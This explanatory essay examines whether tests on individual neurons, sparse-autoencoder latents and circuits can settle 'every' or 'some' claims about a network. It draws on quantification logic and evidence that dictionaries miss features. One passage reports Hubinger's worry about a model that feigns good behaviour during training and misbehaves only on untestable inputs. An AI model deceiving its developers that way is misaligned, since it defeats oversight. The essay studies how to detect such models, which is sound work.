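# Checking "Every" and "Some" Claims About the Inside of a Neural Network by Testing Instances

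## What the claims say and which parts of a network they are about

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's numbers, so nobody knows in advance what any part is for. Researchers usually study parts singly or in small groups, but many of the claims they care about are more general, such as that every feature of a model is harmless, that some circuit in it computes a certain answer, or that no part of it represents a certain fact. Whether tests on particular parts can settle such a claim depends partly on its logic and partly on what counts as a part.

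### The parts

Most of this work concerns language models, which take in a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which a stack of layers repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each token. An activation is the number or list of numbers that a part of the network outputs on a given input. Activations change with the input, while the weights are set during training and stay the same for every input.

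A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. In a transformer, the neurons sit in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. One well-known type, the induction head, helps a model predict "B" after "A" when "A B" occurred earlier in the text. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that the heads in a layer can be understood as operating independently, each adding its result to a running total.

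That running total is the residual stream. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the update that one layer makes in two steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the content of the stream when it enters the layer. The stream carries information between layers and does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Neurons are different because the function inside the MLP acts on each one separately, which gives a reason to ask what a particular neuron does.

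A feature is a property that the network represents internally, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe the activation when several features are present as the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen" because something like gender has a direction. A feature may line up with a single neuron, but it doesn't have to.

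A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can use more if it tolerates some overlap. The 2022 paper demonstrated this by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint trace of others, but rare features are seldom active at the same time.

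Superposition became the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, though its proponents called it very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks. One of the original proponents, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since turned against it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he argued in October 2026 that a famous neuron in an image model, which fired for both cat faces and car fronts, had been a V-shape detector all along.

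If features do overlap, researchers need a tool to pull them apart, and the commonest is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild an activation h from a few active units:

SAE(h) = D φ(E h + b) + c ≈ h

The encoder matrix E turns h into a much longer list of numbers, the function φ leaves only a small share of them above zero, and the decoder matrix D rebuilds h from what is left. Training sets both matrices and the offsets b and c. Each entry in the long list is a latent, and each latent has its own column in D, which is a direction in the model's activation space and a candidate feature. The full list of latents is the dictionary. A transcoder has the same form but takes the input of an MLP and approximates the MLP's output.

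Dictionaries are large. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and, according to Anthropic's summary, found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, one dictionary for a single point in GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI model whose stream has 768 dimensions) holds 24,576 latents. Each latent has an index, and most have a label, which a language model writes after looking at text that activates the latent. For example, latent 8,970 in one dictionary for the open model Qwen3-32B is labelled "clamping" on Neuronpedia. Both the index and the label belong to the auxiliary network. What we can learn from them about the original model depends on how closely the auxiliary network matches it, and Ladner and Althoff complain that researchers mostly check the match on ordinary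 text.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that together carry out some task. The idea goes back to work on image models in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which gives the simple example of networks that detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two. The connections are the circuit's edges, and researchers choose which components they link. Many recent circuits for language models link latents, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give a basis just as sparse, so the same behaviour may have one circuit made of latents and another made of neurons.

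To find out whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they remove its contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and check whether the output changes. Activation patching uses two inputs that call for different answers, such as a question about Paris and the same question about Rome. Researchers copy one component's activation from the Paris run into the Rome run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, the component carried some of the information that distinguishes the two inputs. Researchers can also amplify a component. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, whose answers then mentioned the bridge even when it was irrelevant.

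### "Every", "some" and "no"

All these tests examine particular components on particular inputs, but an "every" or "some" claim is about a whole collection, called its domain. The domain might be the neurons of a model, the latents of a dictionary, the edges of a circuit or the possible inputs. An instance is the claim applied to one member of the domain. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so the claim "some neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to French" has 307,200 instances and is true if at least one of them is true. The corresponding "every" claim is true only if all of them are true. A true instance of a "some" claim is called a witness, and a false instance of an "every" claim is called a counterexample.

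One example proves a "some" claim, and one counterexample refutes an "every" claim, no matter how large the domain is. Refuting a "some" claim or proving an "every" claim requires testing the whole domain or finding an argument that covers the untested part. If a researcher tests 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL and finds none that responds to French, any of the remaining 306,700 still might. Similarly, finding 500 harmless neurons does not establish that every neuron is harmless.

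An experiment by Ladner and Althoff shows this asymmetry. They tested whether the latents that are most active on a sentence stay active when someone rewords it. With GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, swapping a single word for a synonym reduced the overlap between the top 20 latents before and after to 0.27 at the worst layer, where 1 would mean the same 20. (Some of the change may lie in GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed on 21% of these small rewordings.) This drop in overlap is a counterexample to any claim that the top latents survive every harmless rewording. But an attack, they write, "only witnesses a single bad input", so a rewording that nobody tried could reduce the overlap further.

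"No neuron responds to French" is an "every" claim, because it means that every neuron fails to respond to French. In symbols, ¬∃x F(x) is equivalent to ∀x ¬F(x), where F(x) means "neuron x responds to French", ∃ stands for "some", ∀ for "every" and ¬ for "not". One neuron that responds to French therefore refutes the claim, but a search that finds none proves it only if the search was complete.

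Claims in the interpretability literature seldom wear their logical form openly. Here are five typical ones, written out:

| Claim | Written out | What one case can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Latent 4,012 responds to Arabic" | For every input, latent 4,012 is active if the input contains Arabic (and, usually, only if it does) | One input can refute it |
| "Some direction encodes truth" | There is a direction such that, for every statement, the activation's position along it separates true from false | One direction can prove it, if it works for every statement |
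| "Most neurons have one meaning" | For more than half of the neurons, a single meaning accounts for the neuron's activity on every input | One neuron can neither prove nor refute it |
| "Every edge in this circuit matters for some input" | For every edge, there is an input on which removing the edge changes the output | One input can settle one edge |
| "No feature of this kind exists" | Every feature is of some other kind | One feature can refute it |

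The claim about latent 4,012 is general because it covers all inputs, even though it concerns a single component and doesn't contain the word "every". Such claims tend to fail in their "only if" half. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, mentions a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that turned out to be active on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no visible connection to religion. This kind of mistake is easy to make because the examples researchers see come from a tiny part of what a model might have to read. Those on the page for the "clamping" latent, for instance, come from 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, or about two million tokens.

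One witness is enough to prove "some direction encodes truth", but finding and confirming one is harder than it sounds. Directions form a continuum, so nobody can check them one at a time. To confirm a candidate, a researcher must show that it works for every statement, which is again an "every" claim. Refuting the claim about edges is difficult for the same reason, because a counterexample would be an edge that matters on no input, and no short list of inputs can establish that.

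"Most" is a claim about a proportion, which a random sample can estimate. Cammarata put the share of neurons with one main meaning at about 70% in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, the preliminary figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything* are roughly 90% with one main job, about 7% with two related jobs and 2–4% not yet understood. These are shares of neuron "poles", which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. How informative the percentages are depends on what counts as one meaning. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. If the 90% figure is exactly right, it refutes the claim that every neuron has one meaning.

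The remaining few per cent could be what matters for safety. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means picking a piece of the model and understanding it, as in "what does attention head X do?". Worst-case transparency means answering a question about the entire model, such as "does X exist in the model anywhere?". An account of what a head does is as general about inputs as the claim about latent 4,012, so Hubinger is not quite right to describe best-case transparency as free of quantifiers, the logician's term for words like "every" and "some". It lacks only a quantifier over components, which is the one that matters for Hubinger's argument. Safety requires that no part of the model is dangerous, and showing that one part is safe, however convincingly,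 establishes only one instance of that claim.

Testing behaviour from the outside does not get around the problem. Hubinger's main worry is a model that behaves well because it is playing along with its training, and that would misbehave only in situations too hard for its developers to simulate. A counterexample exists in that case, but nobody can produce the input that would reveal it, so researchers have to search the model's internals. They could try to understand the model piece by piece until they understand all of it, and then check the property directly. Hubinger doubts that this is the easiest way, and warns that deception could sit in the interactions between parts that researchers understand well. Nanda gives a sillier example, reported by Hindustan Times, in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for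 socks. The claim "every neuron is harmless" could therefore be true of a model even if "every circuit is harmless" is false.

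## True of every name or true of every thing

To test a component, a researcher must first pick it out with an index, a direction or a description. This report calls anything that picks out a component a name. A finding that every feature of a model passed a safety test therefore strictly covers only the features on someone's list of names. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how claims about every named thing relate to claims about every thing, named or not.

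A tiny network can show the difference. Suppose two neurons store three features, each as a direction in the plane of their two activations. French text pushes the activations along 0 degrees, recipes along 120 degrees and instructions for making weapons along 240 degrees. A later part of the network adds the two activations and flips the sign of the total to get a "danger score", and it triggers a dangerous answer if the score is above 1.2. The table shows each feature on its own at full strength.

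| Feature | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0° | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Recipes | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.37 |
| Weapons | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 | 1.37 |

This is superposition on a small scale, and the overlap is easy to undo. When only French is present, the activation is 1 along the French direction and −0.5 along each of the others, so ignoring negative values recovers the right feature. Only the weapons feature is harmful. Suppose a researcher studies this network with a dictionary of two latents, with latent 1 along the French direction and latent 2 along the recipe direction. Both latents pass the test, and whether "every feature is harmless" is true depends on what "every" means.

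### The two readings

On the substitutional reading, "every" and "some" concern names. If F is a property and F(t) is the sentence that applies it to the name t, the truth conditions are:

"Every x is F" is true if and only if F(t) is true for every name t.

"Some x is F" is true if and only if F(t) is true for at least one name t.

On the objectual reading, they concern the things in the domain, whether or not anybody has named them:

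"Every x is F" is true if and only if F is true of every thing in the domain.

"Some x is F" is true if and only if F is true of at least one thing in the domain.

With latents 1 and 2 as the only names, "every feature is harmless" is true substitutionally but false objectually. "Some feature is harmful" is true objectually but false substitutionally, because no name yields a true instance. One unnamed feature is enough to make a false "every" claim pass and a true "some" claim fail. The reverse mistake can't happen as long as every name refers to something in the domain. As the blog post *Substitutional Quantification* notes, whatever is true of every thing is then true under every name, while the converse holds only if everything has a name. A named counterexample therefore refutes an "every" claim on both readings.

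Anyone who worries about a model's safety wants the objectual reading, since a feature can do damage without being on a list. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell laid the groundwork for the substitutional reading in *Principia Mathematica*. The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus set out to revive it in *Interpreting quantification* (1962) because she thought that reading "some" as "there exists" confused generality with existence. People accept "Pegasus is a winged horse", at least as a statement about mythology. If "some" means "there exists", it seems to follow that a winged horse exists. On the substitutional reading, it follows only that "x is a winged horse" has a true instance.

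Marcus also pointed out that this reading shows how "every" is similar to "and", and "some" to "or". With only two latents, "every feature is harmless" amounts to "latent 1 is harmless and latent 2 is harmless". An "and" statement like this describes fairly well what a series of tests establishes, whatever the researcher meant to find out.

Other philosophers doubted that the substitutional reading could stand on its own. John Wallace and Leslie Tharp argued that an adequate definition of truth for it would have to bring in, covertly, the things that the names stand for. Saul Kripke answered them in 1976 in "Is There a Problem about Substitutional Quantification?", which Bezembinder (2018), in *Substitutional Quantification, Satisfaction and Denotation*, reconstructs in detail. Kripke started from a basic language in which it is already settled which sentences are true. He let any class of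 its expressions serve as the names and added three rules:

- "Not A" is true when A is not true.
- "A and B" is true when A and B both are.
- "Some x is F" is true when putting some name for x gives a true sentence.

Kripke proved that these rules determine whether each sentence in the larger language is true, and the rules never refer to the things that the names stand for. He concluded that the two readings are separate, legitimate concepts, and gave the substitutional one its own symbols (Σ for "some" and Π for "every").

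Kripke did not think that the substitutional reading made things dispensable, since they may be needed to settle the basic sentences. Bezembinder adds that if there are infinitely many basic sentences, nobody can settle them one by one, and a general rule for settling them often has to mention what the words refer to. On this view, the two readings of "every" connect to the world at different points. The substitutional reading connects only through its instances, so a claim read that way can be no more reliable than the individual tests behind it.

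### Replies about unnamed things

The best-known objection to the substitutional reading, from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, is that some things may have no name. No list, even an infinite one, can include every member of an uncountable domain, such as the real numbers. Names built from a finite alphabet can always be listed, so some members of such a domain have no name. Hugly and Sayward (1982), in *Indenumerability and Substitutional Quantification*, quote Quine's claim that "no lavishness with names can prevent there being nameless objects in a generous universe". Directions form an uncountable domain too. An angle can be any real number from 0 up to 360 degrees, so even the plane of two neurons contains more directions than any ordinary language has names.

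One reply is to count more expressions as names. The philosopher C. J. F. Williams offered "something is an unnamed pigeon at Trafalgar Square" as a truth that comes out false on the substitutional reading. Ludlow answers in *Substitutional Semantics and Natural Language Quantification* that descriptions and pointing phrases are also allowed, so "the pigeon on the statue of Churchill" will do. A researcher without a latent for the weapons feature could pick it out as "the feature that pushes neuron 2 furthest below zero". I find this convincing about pigeons, but it helps a researcher only if somebody thinks of the description and then finds out what it describes.

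Ludlow grants that descriptions, like names, are too few to cover an uncountable domain, and mentions the logician Leon Henkin's suggestion of letting infinite decimals name the real numbers. Parsons (1971), in *A Plea for Substitutional Quantification*, instead allows names with an open slot, such as "the direction at θ degrees", which reaches every direction in the plane as θ varies. But to cover all directions, θ has to range over every real number, named or not, which is the objectual reading again. Parsons accepts a mixture of the two readings in such cases.

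According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* (2024), Marcus later replied that the objection doesn't threaten a philosopher who doubts that uncountable collections exist, and that it helps Quine's side little anyway. By a theorem of Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem, any set of sentences in a standard first-order language that is true of some uncountable domain is also true of some countable one. The theorem works as a debating point against Quine, who recognised only first-order logic as logic. It doesn't help someone studying a particular network, who can't replace the network's features with a more convenient domain.

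A real computer can represent only finitely many vectors. If each number takes up 16 bits, a vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions takes up 65,536 bits, so there are 2^65,536 possible vectors. Each has its own string of bits as a name, so Quine's objection no longer applies. The practical obstacle remains, though, because 2^65,536 is a number with 19,729 digits, and no one will ever test more than a tiny fraction of those vectors.

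### When the readings agree

Bezembinder draws three conditions from Kripke's paper. Given a shared domain, the two readings always give the same answer if every name picks out something in the domain, everything in the domain has a name, and the property does not depend on how one names the thing. The two-latent dictionary did not meet the second condition, and the other two can fail just as easily.

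Suppose the network had no weapons feature, but a badly trained dictionary contained a latent at 225 degrees. Pushing the activations in that direction gives a danger score of 1.41 and a dangerous answer. "Some feature is harmful" now seems to have a witness, although no feature points that way. The latent is like the name "Pegasus", which refers to nothing in the domain. Richard (1998), in *Quantifiers, substitutional and objectual*, uses that name to show that "something is a mythological animal" can be true substitutionally and untrue objectually. Empty names can thus make a true "every" claim fail, which unnamed things cannot do.

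The condition about naming fails most often with beliefs. John may believe that he can see the Morning Star and not believe that he can see the Evening Star, though both are the planet Venus. "John believes that he can see x" is then true under one name and false under the other, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is true of Venus itself. "Has a reassuring label" works the same way. If two latents both point along the weapons direction, one labelled "chemistry" and the other "weapons", whether that direction has a reassuring label depends on which latent one looks up. The danger score, by contrast, depends only on the direction. A finding that every feature has a reassuring label is therefore about the labels, however good they are.

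Using the two neurons as names breaks two conditions. Neuron 1's axis lies along the French direction, so it can name the French feature. Neuron 2's axis is at 90 degrees, where there is no feature, so it names nothing, and recipes and weapons are left without names. With the other neuron at zero, setting either neuron to 1 gives a danger score of −1, and setting it to −1 gives a score of 1, still below the threshold. Both neurons pass the test in both directions because the harm appears only when both are negative. "Every neuron is harmless" is true here on either reading, but its domain is neurons rather than features.

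Counting names doesn't show that every thing has one. In *Adding a Few Names*, Bencivenga considers a domain where each thing has exactly one name, and points out that moving a name to another thing leaves the first without one. Requiring two names for each thing, or any other finite number, only postpones the problem, since moving a name can still leave something with fewer than the required number. Suppose the researcher adds a latent 3 for the weapons feature, and retraining the dictionary then shifts it to the recipe direction. There are still three latents for three features, but the weapons feature no longer has one, so "every feature is harmless" passes again.

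Even when all the conditions hold, the agreement covers only "every" and "some". Extra names for the same thing don't affect those claims, but they distort counts. Ludlow gives the example "exactly one person wrote *Waverley*", which comes out false if one counts names, because "Scott" and "Sir Walter" both yield true instances. If a dictionary had five latents for French and one each for recipes and weapons, six of its seven latents (86%) would be harmless, but only two of the three features (67%). Grouping the names that stand for the same thing fixes this in principle, but it requires knowing which names go together, and Ludlow shows that it becomes unwieldy for "most".

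### Sufficient sets of instances

Named instances can determine whether "every" and "some" claims are true even if most things in the domain have no name. Hugly and Sayward define a condition weaker than naming everything: whenever something in the domain has a property that the language can express, some named thing has it too. So if "every x is F" is false, some named thing is not F.

They also proved that this weaker condition is always within reach. For any first-order language with countably many names and predicates, and any domain however large, adding countably many names is enough. The proof runs roughly as follows:

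1. List all the conditions with one open slot that the language can express, including those that will use the new names. There are only countably many.
2. Order the list so that each new name is assigned before any condition that mentions it needs a witness.
3. Go down the list. Whenever something in the domain meets the condition, choose one such thing and give it the next new name.

In the end, if anything meets a condition, something with a name meets it. This refutes Quine's remark about lavishness, at least as a claim about when the two readings must give different truth values. A lavish universe will still contain nameless things, but they need not affect which "every" and "some" sentences of the language are true.

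The theorem guarantees that suitable names exist without giving a way to find them. Step 3 amounts to advice to put a harmful feature on the list if there is one, which is sound but assumes that the search has already succeeded.

A set of instances chosen in advance is sufficient for testing an "every" claim if it is guaranteed to contain a counterexample whenever the claim is false. The set containing only the weapons feature does contain the counterexample to "every feature is harmless", but a researcher could rely on it only by knowing beforehand that if any feature is harmful, that one is. Without that knowledge, the researcher needs all three features. Sufficiency also depends on the property being tested, so knowing where harm would show up doesn't help test "every feature is silent on French text".

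Testing a small set can be enough if we know how the network works. The danger score is a weighted sum of the two activations, so its values for the two neurons determine its value in every direction. Each neuron scores −1 when set to 1, so the weapons feature scores (−0.5 × −1) + (−0.87 × −1) = 1.37. This calculation, the simplest case of mathematics replacing a search, reveals a harm we would have missed if we had recorded only that both neurons passed.

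### When every instance has a proof

Everything in a domain can also have a name without anyone being able to know that it does. Hugly and Sayward (1988), in *Why Substitutional Quantification Does Not Express Existence*, imagine people who explore for cows and number them in order of discovery. At some point they may have numbered every cow, but if the claim covers all regions of space, nobody could know that they had. So even when they are certain that each numbered cow is F, they don't accept "every cow is F", because they lack the premise that there are no other cows. Likewise, testing three features of a network and finding each one harmless would prove that every feature is harmless only if we added the premise that the network has no other features.

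That premise looks easy to supply for the natural numbers, since the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on name them all. Even so, a system of arithmetic can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Omega-completeness* calls a system omega-complete if it can prove "every number is A" whenever it can prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and all the other instances. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem in effect established that formal arithmetic lacks this property, which makes it omega-incomplete.

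Gödel's example was the general statement "No number encodes a proof of this statement," which in effect means that the statement can't be proved. If the axioms are consistent, they don't prove it. For any particular number, a calculation then confirms that the number doesn't encode a proof, and the axioms are strong enough to prove the result of that calculation. Every instance is therefore provable, but no single proof from the axioms covers all the numbers.

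A proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many instances. On the substitutional reading, the infinite list of instances entails the general statement, but no finite part of the list does, so ordinary proofs can't capture everything that follows. Dunn and Belnap (1968), in *The substitution interpretation of the quantifiers*, dealt with this limit by changing the definition of what follows from what. One can get omega-completeness by taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom, but no mechanical procedure can list those axioms.

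How to respond to the gap is partly a matter of policy. Hugly and Sayward imagine two groups of mathematicians who share the same axioms and know that each instance is provable. One group accepts the general statement on that basis, and the other waits for a proof of the statement itself. Hugly and Sayward conjecture that substitutional talk differs from objectual talk in this willingness to treat the instances as settling the question. People who mean "every" objectually still allow for a counterexample that isn't among their instances.

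Omega-incompleteness is easy to confuse with omega-inconsistency, which is a stronger condition. *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022) defines a theory as omega-inconsistent if, for some property, one can prove every numbered instance and also prove that the general statement is false. Such a theory can still be consistent. For example, in a theory of the real numbers, one can prove for each natural number that its square is not 2, and also disprove "for every x, the square of x is not 2", because √2 is a counterexample that no numeral names.

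A network has finitely many neurons, each with an index, so we can test them all and know that we have missed none. If texts can be of any length, we can't test them all, even though every text can serve as its own name. Features are harder to classify, because a network's specification doesn't list them.

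## What "every feature" ranges over

Attention heads, weights and the latents of a trained dictionary can be listed completely, just as neurons can. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 36,864 MLP neurons and roughly 124 million weights, each with a fixed place in the model's files. Each latent of a trained dictionary has a fixed place in the dictionary's file.

Neurons and attention heads can be listed, but they are poor stand-ins for features. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network's architecture does not mark its natural divisions, because both neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, a list of neurons is closer to a list of features than they thought, though the remaining neurons would still not match single features.

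Researchers don't agree on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned, warily, towards defining a feature as any property that would get its own neuron in a large enough network. On that definition, the features of a small model depend on what some larger model would do, so nobody could list them all by inspecting the small model alone.

### Why one cannot remove directions one by one

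If every feature had its own neuron, a list of neurons would do. If the features lay at right angles to one another but in unknown directions, a researcher could still find them all with a version of the Gram–Schmidt process, a standard method in linear algebra:

1. Find a direction with a clear meaning.
2. Subtract from every activation the part that lies along it.
3. Look for the next direction in what remains.

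Subtracting one direction removes one dimension and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. In a space of 768 dimensions, nothing remains after 768 subtractions, so the researcher knows when the list is complete.

Elhage and colleagues point out that step 2 no longer works under superposition, because features overlap and subtracting one damages others. In the three-feature network from the previous section, for example, the French direction lies along neuron 1, so subtracting that direction sets neuron 1 to zero.

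| Feature | Activations before | Activations after | Danger score before | Danger score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Recipes | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) | −0.37 | −0.87 |
| Weapons | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, −0.87) | 1.37 | 0.87 |

Recipes and weapons now lie on the same line and point in opposite directions. Suppose the researcher notices the recipes first and records a direction at 90 degrees, 30 degrees off the true direction. Subtracting it leaves nothing, so the search ends with two directions for three features. Both directions have a danger score of −1 at full strength. Even pushing the second direction backwards only gives a score of 1, below the threshold of 1.2, so the test misses the harmful feature.

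The halfway stage is also misleading. Removing the French direction lowers the score of text about weapons from 1.37 to 0.87, so the text no longer triggers the dangerous answer. Someone who ran only this ablation might conclude that the French feature was responsible.

Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem by learning all their directions together. But researchers have to choose the number of latents before training, and the number of dimensions no longer determines when the list is complete.

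### What dictionaries leave out

Even a large dictionary can miss many concepts. In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. For each concept they tried, they looked at the five latents most active at the end of a short prompt, and a person judged whether any of the labels identified the concept.

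Rare concepts were the most likely to lack their own latent. About 12 million of the latents were ever active, and a concept that came up once in 12 million tokens had a roughly even chance of having its own. If the pattern holds, a dictionary would need about a billion active latents to have the same chance of including a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens. Several broader latents can together identify a borough that has no latent of its own, so the information may still be present. But someone who tests latents one at a time never tests that borough's representation as a unit.

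Larger dictionaries recover some of what smaller ones miss. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, took eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones. If a transplanted latent made the smaller dictionary's reconstructions more accurate, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. This tended to happen when its cosine similarity to every latent already there was below 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. A value of 0.7 means about 45 degrees, which is close in a space where random directions are nearly perpendicular.)

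By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary (43%) had no counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of these latents was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Across all eight dictionaries, the average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, but each doubling in size reduced it by less than the one before.

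The error left after reconstruction may not consist only of features that a bigger dictionary would capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error, which is the original activation minus its reconstruction. They found that a linear function of the activation could predict 15% to 72% of it across dictionaries of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

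The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, as it should if it contains features they have yet to learn. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, however, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size even when dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active latents stayed fixed. In some other layers it shrank a little. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Those gaps are too small to show that the two parts differ in kind. The roughly constant size of the unpredictable part is better evidence that they do, since a part made up of unlearned features should shrink.

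Adding either part of the remainder back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the remainder isn't just noise. A finding that every latent is harmless therefore doesn't cover everything that affects the model's behavior.

### Six parts or nine combinations

Even the latents in a dictionary may not be single features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild the directions of 49,152 latents from a smaller set of 2,304 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the decomposition is far from exact, because the smaller set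 accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions.

Training can lead a dictionary to represent combinations of features even when the network's own features are simple. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe every coloured shape, but it needs two active latents for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so it needs only one. Since training rewards having few active latents, the larger dictionary may have latents for the nine combinations and none for the six individual features.

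The choice between these lists can decide whether an "every" claim is true. Suppose neither "blue" nor "square" does any harm alone, but the two together trigger a dangerous answer. Activating the six latents one at a time never triggers that answer, but activating the nine one at a time does, at "blue square". "Every latent is harmless" is therefore true of the first dictionary and false of the second, although the network is the same. The same holds for the claim "Some latent stands for blue".

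A broad latent in a small dictionary can also split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a list that is unique, complete and made up of indivisible parts, and that the right size depends on the task.

### Same model, same data, different latents

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ, because training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, keeping the model, the data and the order of the data the same. They paired up the latents of two dictionaries so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity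 of at least 0.7.

In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of the latents were shared. In one with 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary was active on characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only that other dictionary would have had no close match for the country-name latent and no sign that anything was missing.

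Dictionaries varied less in a larger experiment. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent in one dictionary had a close match in about 75% of the others. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the experiment used a different model and smaller dictionaries, and compared only the decoder directions.

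The unstable latents also mattered less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable latents, and often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable latents, even when four times as many were removed. These results are reassuring about the typical unstable latent, but less so about the claim that "every feature is harmless", because one rare but dangerous feature would hardly affect an average.

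Stability doesn't prove completeness either. All 96 runs used the same method on the same data, so if that method tends to overlook rare features, every run can miss the same one. Stability does provide some protection against finding structure in noise. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred across seeds, yet automatic labels for those latents could still score well.

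Disagreement between dictionaries could mean there is no correct list, or that there is one and the method can't find it. A simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues shows that the method can miss a list that exists. They built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. For the 20 in the plane, the dictionaries found directions in roughly the right region but divided it up differently each time, so a given direction reappeared only about a quarter of the time. GPT-2's unstable latents also cluster in a region that stays much the same from seed to seed, though that does not prove they arise in the same way.

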